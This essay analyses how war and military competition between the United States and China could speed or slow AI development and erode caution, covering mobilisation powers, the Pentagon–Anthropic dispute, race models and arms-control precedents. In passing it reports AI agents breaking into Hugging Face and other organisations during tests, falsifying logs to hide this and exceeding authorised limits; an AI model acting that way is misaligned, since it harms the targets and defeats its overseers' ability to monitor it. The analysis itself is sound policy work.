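China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further. After a formal mobilisation, the government can requisition civilian property and call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service. It could therefore requisition chips and call up AI researchers. The state also owns the main electricity grid companies and telecoms operators.

Chinese authorities already steer AI companies in peacetime. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Electricity is probably China's greatest advantage in a mobilisation. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that in ten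 years China had built generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total.

These powers don't guarantee faster progress. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips after the authorities had encouraged it to use them, according to the *Financial Times*. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that local governments had backed a rush to build AI data centres, many of which then stood idle. Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused.

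### Proposals for a state project

Aschenbrenner also made the best-known forecast of an American mobilisation, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation.

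His main reason was security, since he thought no private company could keep its models safe from Chinese spies. He also thought an elected government should control a technology this powerful, and that competing companies would neglect safety. He admitted he wasn't confident the government would do the job well.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. It proposed giving the leading AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and giving AI products the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

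*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports deeper government involvement but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. It also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders can't check this claim, but American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese companies.

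The government has so far chosen something much smaller. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could use AI in fields such as fusion and new materials. In December the department announced more than $320 million in funding and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It published a list of 26 scientific challenges in February 2026.

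The Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to science. It does not merge AI companies or pool their chips. The Energy Department's largest planned AI machine, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. xAI already had about that many at one site in 2024, though they were an older type.

By early December 2026, the leading AI companies were still separate and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for AI. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet passed, but the government would have to move much faster to meet them.

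### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic showed how hard it can be for a government to get what it wants from an AI company, even during a war. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By early 2026, Claude was the only AI system in the department's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

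The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that AI could turn scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the government and said that, to his knowledge, the exceptions had not held back the armed forces' use of Claude.

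The administration replied that the exceptions let a company make military policy in place of the government and the American people, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal".

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to unconditional military use of its AI or face emergency federal powers (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won't give US military unconditional AI use* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it.

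The government chose to exclude Anthropic. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law covered only the use of Claude in the Department of War's own contracts. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the formal letter was limited in the same way. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the armed forces, then in major combat operations, found a replacement.

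The government relied on two laws, and the cases went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against it again in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record offered to justify those actions "slim". In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. It thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

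The Washington court then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

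In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)), and the government opposed the request in November. Samuel Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

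The Pentagon never tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to change a model. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its restrictions was a different product. The government could have argued that it was the same product on different terms.

The dispute seems to have done little harm to Anthropic's ability to develop AI. The company later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Pentagon may have lost more. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI, and pointed to the government's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The Pentagon can reasonably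 answer that a model is less useful in wartime if it might refuse to do part of the job. But a government that needed every leading developer for a national project would have much less freedom to exclude one.

### How much money could add

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figures that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American output at their peaks. The same share of 2026 output, which was roughly $32 trillion, would be about $128 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, or 2.3 per cent of output, which is nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

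The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies build in many countries and spend some of the money on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Even if only half of the money paid for AI in the United States, that half would be almost three times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project was.

Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since the 2020 fiscal year, less than 2 per cent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. The Pentagon's 2027 request for the Act was $30.4 billion, including large sums for chemicals, minerals and missiles.

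A government at war could spend far more on AI than the United States spent on the atomic bomb. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted about 40 per cent of its output to the war. Today, 5 per cent of its output would be $1.6 trillion, more than twice the four companies' planned investment. But most of that money could not buy chips, because too few would have been made. If the government added $128 billion, spending would rise by 18 per cent. If a third of that money bought extra equipment and the rest went into higher prices, developers would get only 6 per cent more equipment.

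The $128 billion would do more good where private investors have held back. It would pay for almost half of TSMC's planned expansion in Arizona, including some of the packaging plants that the United States lacks. Those plants would take years to build, so a government would have to start building them before the war to benefit during it.

### What war would take away

A war could also reduce private spending. If the four companies cut their planned investment by 18 per cent, that would cancel out a government programme as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project. A war over Taiwan could easily cause a cut this large. Bloomberg estimates that American output would fall by 6.6 per cent, which implies a deep recession in which customers would buy less software and advertising and investors would find it harder to raise money. Foreign investors might withdraw, or the government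 might exclude them for security reasons.

The government could replace some of this income by becoming a large customer. But a company that depends on one buyer would have less reason to make its models useful to everyone else, and that buyer might want different things from the models.

Staff would be harder to replace. A large share of leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and strict security checks could keep many of them out of a state project. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, which might drive away Americans too. But governments can make exceptions. Enrico Fermi was officially an enemy alien for most of 1942, while he led work on the first nuclear reactor. Similar exceptions for Chinese-born researchers would greatly reduce both the loss of staff and the protection from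 spies.

The armed forces would also want chips for themselves. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. A new model might take months to train, so in a war officials would have good reason to run existing models as much as possible, which would leave fewer chips for training.

### A pooled training run

A state project could still produce a jump in capability, because today's companies divide their chips among many tasks and duplicate one another's work. Suppose four companies have 100 units of compute each, and the largest training run at any of them uses 25. The remaining compute is used to run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers. If the government puts half of all the chips into one run, that run uses 200 units, eight times as many as the largest run before.

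The worked example for Taiwan assumed that effective compute normally grows 7.5-fold a year. At that rate, an eightfold increase equals about a year of progress. In practice, the pool would waste some of its chips, because Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips need different software and distant data centres exchange data slowly.

The companies could also share their methods. In the earlier secrecy example, if they shared all four methods instead of each learning only one rival's, they would get about 1.56 times as much from the same chips.

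| Pooled run | Increase in effective compute | Equivalent peacetime progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 units, nothing wasted | 8× | 12.4 months |
| 200 units, 40% wasted | 4.8× | 9.3 months |
| 200 units, 40% wasted, all methods shared | 7.5× | 12 months |
| 100 units because the armed forces take the rest, 40% wasted | 2.4× | 5.2 months |

The gain depends heavily on how well the government manages the merger. If the companies made no progress for six months while officials vetted staff and moved equipment, a jump of 9.3 months would shrink to 3.3. In the last case in the table, the same delay would leave the project nearly a month behind. A single project might also pursue only one approach where four companies would have tried several. Managers could avoid this by keeping rival teams, as the atomic bomb programme did, but each team would then have fewer chips.

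The case for pooling is strongest when new chips stop arriving. In the Taiwan example, losing 90 per cent of new supply put a developer about 4.6 months behind after one year. A pooled run with 40 per cent waste would more than make up for that, provided the merger didn't take long. But the companies can combine their existing chips only once. By the end of a second year of reduced supply, the delay would reach about 9.4 months and cancel the gain from pooling.

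## How military competition affects caution in AI development

Military competition can affect how carefully people build advanced AI as well as how soon they build it. It can change how long a developer tests a model before releasing it, how much compute the developer spends on safety research, and whether it trains the next model before anyone understands the last one. A national project that gained a few months by pooling chips could lose far more if it skipped the tests that show whether its model is safe.

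In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A more capable system that escaped its developer's control could do much more damage, including to countries that had no part in building it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts this loss of control as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and starting a war. The paper accepts that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

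### A race in which safety costs speed

Hoffman's tournament model leaves out the risks that rivals take to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of those risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

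A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose total safety, its score would be −0.2. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just below 0.7, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.7. It would get only 0.5 by letting its rival win, so it would compete.

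The stronger team therefore has to give up safety until the weaker one has nothing to gain by competing. This happens at a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. If it lets its rival win, it has a 60 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. The stronger team wins, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster. At the maximum enmity of 1, the same reasoning gives a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk. In general, when everyone's capability is public, the winner chooses:

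s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1)

Here Δ is the amount by which the leading team's capability exceeds the second team's. The losing team never builds anything, but competing with it leads the winner to take risks.

### Enmity, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, including their own. In the second case, a team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams, it already has a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

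The table shows the average risk of disaster that their formulas give when µ is 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. One exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability. The risk then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

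The odd result is that development is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut safety to make up for it. When teams know everyone's, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy, which this result seems to favor, can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

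### Which assumptions drive the results

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Uncertainty about who will win therefore tends to make races safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning.

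In the two-team case with no information and an enmity of 1, for example, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If luck mattered more and the same cut raised the chance of winning by only 6 points, both would choose about 0.83, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50 to 17 per cent.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also found that a team has less reason to cut corners when it learns it is far ahead or far behind, and more when it learns the race is close. Better intelligence about Chinese AI could therefore make American developers more or less careful, depending on how close the race turns out to be.

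The model also assumes that there is a single prize, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that safety work always slows development. The last assumption is doubtful for ordinary products. A company whose AI system deletes a customer's files will lose the customer, so some safety work pays for itself. The assumption is more realistic for rare, severe dangers, which a company may never see in testing and which would mostly harm other people.

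*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models how far companies push a dangerous technology before they stop, rather than a race to a single finish line. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did. But if the companies can't observe one another well, each may continue, hoping the others give up first. This suggests that monitoring matters a great deal, which is almost the opposite of what Armstrong's model suggests about ignorance. The results differ because these companies can react to one another, while Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once.

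There is little direct evidence on how real developers behave under competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that such pressure leads to corner-cutting, but its idealised setting is very different from that of a company with a board, customers and regulators.

### Whether a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a healthy lead over China partly for the sake of safety. A country a year or two ahead could spend some of that time making its AI safe, while a country only two months ahead could not. The race model gives this argument limited support. With enmity at 0.5, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that leads by 0.5 chooses total safety.

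But the leader has to be willing to use its lead to be more careful. In the model it always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A government that wants military superiority does gain from a wider margin, so it might use the extra months to extend its lead instead.

The lead also has to belong to whoever makes the safety decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, but the best American company has a much smaller lead because its nearest rivals are also American. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and the two models tied on Artificial Analysis's index. Slowing China down would not reduce the pressure from American rivals unless Washington also restrained competition at home. The seven-month lead over China might also disappear almost immediately if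 spies can steal a model.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for a US race to artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) on its own terms. Supporters of a race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments are rational and mostly want to survive.

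They argue that such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But then China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win themselves. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project of that size is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals thought they could win, American victory would be far from certain.

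A country that got past this would face two more dangers. It might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power at home, which could end the democracy the country was trying to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each side gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A government that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from holding back and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 from racing, so it holds back. If it is only 40 per cent sure, it expects 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it races. Inspections that raise its confidence could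 therefore prevent the race.

If racing while the rival held back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice however much the government trusted its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone wouldn't solve it. The dispute is therefore about whether winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks developers can control superintelligence, and that their own government would use it well, will value winning much more than Katzke and Futerman do.

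Their argument against a sudden dash for superintelligence is good. It is weaker if AI improves military power gradually, as Ding and Dafoe expect, because rivals would then have less reason to attack and the leader would have less to win. Competition could still make AI less safe in that case, but through many small decisions that no treaty on superintelligence would cover. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American programme meant to beat China might cause it to start racing.

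### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of attack could restrain a race. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and so would not try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers.

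Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's data centres support part of this claim, but Ukraine and Russia were already at war, and Yandex restored its services within weeks. Attacking an American or Chinese site in peacetime would risk nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country taking that risk over an activity that looks harmless. They also doubt cyberattacks alone would be enough.

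It would be hard to know when to attack a rival's AI project. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missile silos, and even friendly testers often misjudge it. Attacking too early would look like unprovoked aggression, and attacking too late would fail. A government that feared sabotage could also spread its project across many hidden sites. Outsiders would then know even less about how safely the work was being done.

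Still, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it had clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. MAIM might therefore discourage an open race to superintelligence, but it does little to reduce the ordinary pressure to release a model a month early. It also makes misjudging a rival's progress far more dangerous.

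### What the Cold War says about agreement between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than 40 years and still made agreements when they feared the same disaster. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their governments. That August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections, and both kept testing underground for decades.

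Missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union worked when each side could check the other's compliance. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers and defences, which satellites could see. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also let each side send inspectors to the other's bases.

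The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge germ weapons programme after signing it. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

Very large data centres, like missiles, would be hard to hide, because inspectors could find them by their electricity use and heat. But as with germ research, inspectors could not easily tell from outside what the work was for, and a data centre might be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to verify because it would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the economy. This seems too optimistic while the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to millions of people, using the same kinds of chips for both.

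Rivals can sometimes make each other safer without a treaty. In 1962 American officials publicly described electronic locks that prevented unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would do something similar. A method for keeping AI agents inside their test environment could be shared in the same way, since a country loses little if its rival's models stop breaking into other people's computers. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and governments would be less willing to share those.

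### The pauses of 2026

Companies do not always behave like the teams in the race model, and in 2026 some paused work alone. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced the wider pause mentioned earlier, and Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

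These companies had reasons for caution that the model leaves out, such as lawsuits, angry customers and the threat of regulation. The pauses also mostly delayed progress very little. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year on its index, even stopping all progress for two weeks would mean losing about half a point, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. The pauses also came after accidents, and a company that pauses after a small accident may not pause before a large one.

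Competition has affected AI companies' safety rules. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The race model predicts this, because a developer with a close rival risks falling behind if it is as careful as it would otherwise be.

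In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a coordinated slowdown. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety.

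President Trump rejected the idea, and China was a main reason. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI), which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. It may still help, because a company that has promised an audit has to explain why if it skips one.

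### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI before Trump changed his position. In May, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs using the technology. On the morning of his September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments still agreed at the summit to hold another round of talks in the autumn and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their descriptions of the agreement are almost identical, but the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI" (*U.S.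 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

For the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Unless it was told otherwise, the country that was hit might think the attack was deliberate, so the channel could prevent a war even if it didn't make AI safer.

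Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement addresses a real danger, since a country that is losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear launch decisions. But it concerns the use of weapons and leaves companies free to train models as they like.

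The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". This was a clear change from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or dates and was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

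This mixture of rivalry and limited agreement looks a lot like the Cold War in 1963. In the autumn, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most the two governments could agree on, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The promise of guardrails goes beyond those results, but McGuire will be wrong only if the governments agree on something that requires one side to give something up and that the other can check.

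### Whether a delay caused by war would help

Some people who worry about AI might welcome anything that slows it down. If a war over Taiwan cut off most new chips, as in the earlier example, the leading developers would fall about five months behind their peacetime path in the first year. Safety researchers could use that time to study existing models.

During a war, safety researchers would have to compete for chips, because much of their work consists of running experiments on large models. A government at war would also be less willing to accept restrictions on how it uses AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two limits on the use of Claude, and a war with China would put much more pressure on companies to remove such limits.

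The war would also change the race that followed. Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 0.5 before the war and each knows the other's capability. The average risk of disaster in the race model is then 42 per cent. If the war raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 67 per cent, and research done during the delay would have to cut it by more than a third to return it to its pre-war level. The model is very simple, so these numbers illustrate the possible effect of greater hostility and are not a forecast.

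Progress might also resume abruptly. Developers would keep finding better methods during the shortage and apply them to far more chips once supplies returned. In the Taiwan example, a developer that suddenly received the chips it had missed in the first year would more than double its compute and make up the five months almost at once. Testers would then have less time to examine each step than if there had been no war.

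An agreed pause of the same length would be much more useful, because governments could keep chips available for safety research, let inspectors in and decide together how to restart. War destroys the contacts that make such an agreement possible. After the First World War, the boycott of German scientists lasted until 1926. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union, its ally a year earlier, refused the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

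A war could make the next AI race safer if it left one side too far ahead to challenge, or if it horrified both sides into accepting inspections. Neither is likely after a war over Taiwan, which could damage the chip supplies of both the United States and China and leave them as hostile nuclear powers. The nuclear test ban and the hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis, which both governments ended without fighting each other.
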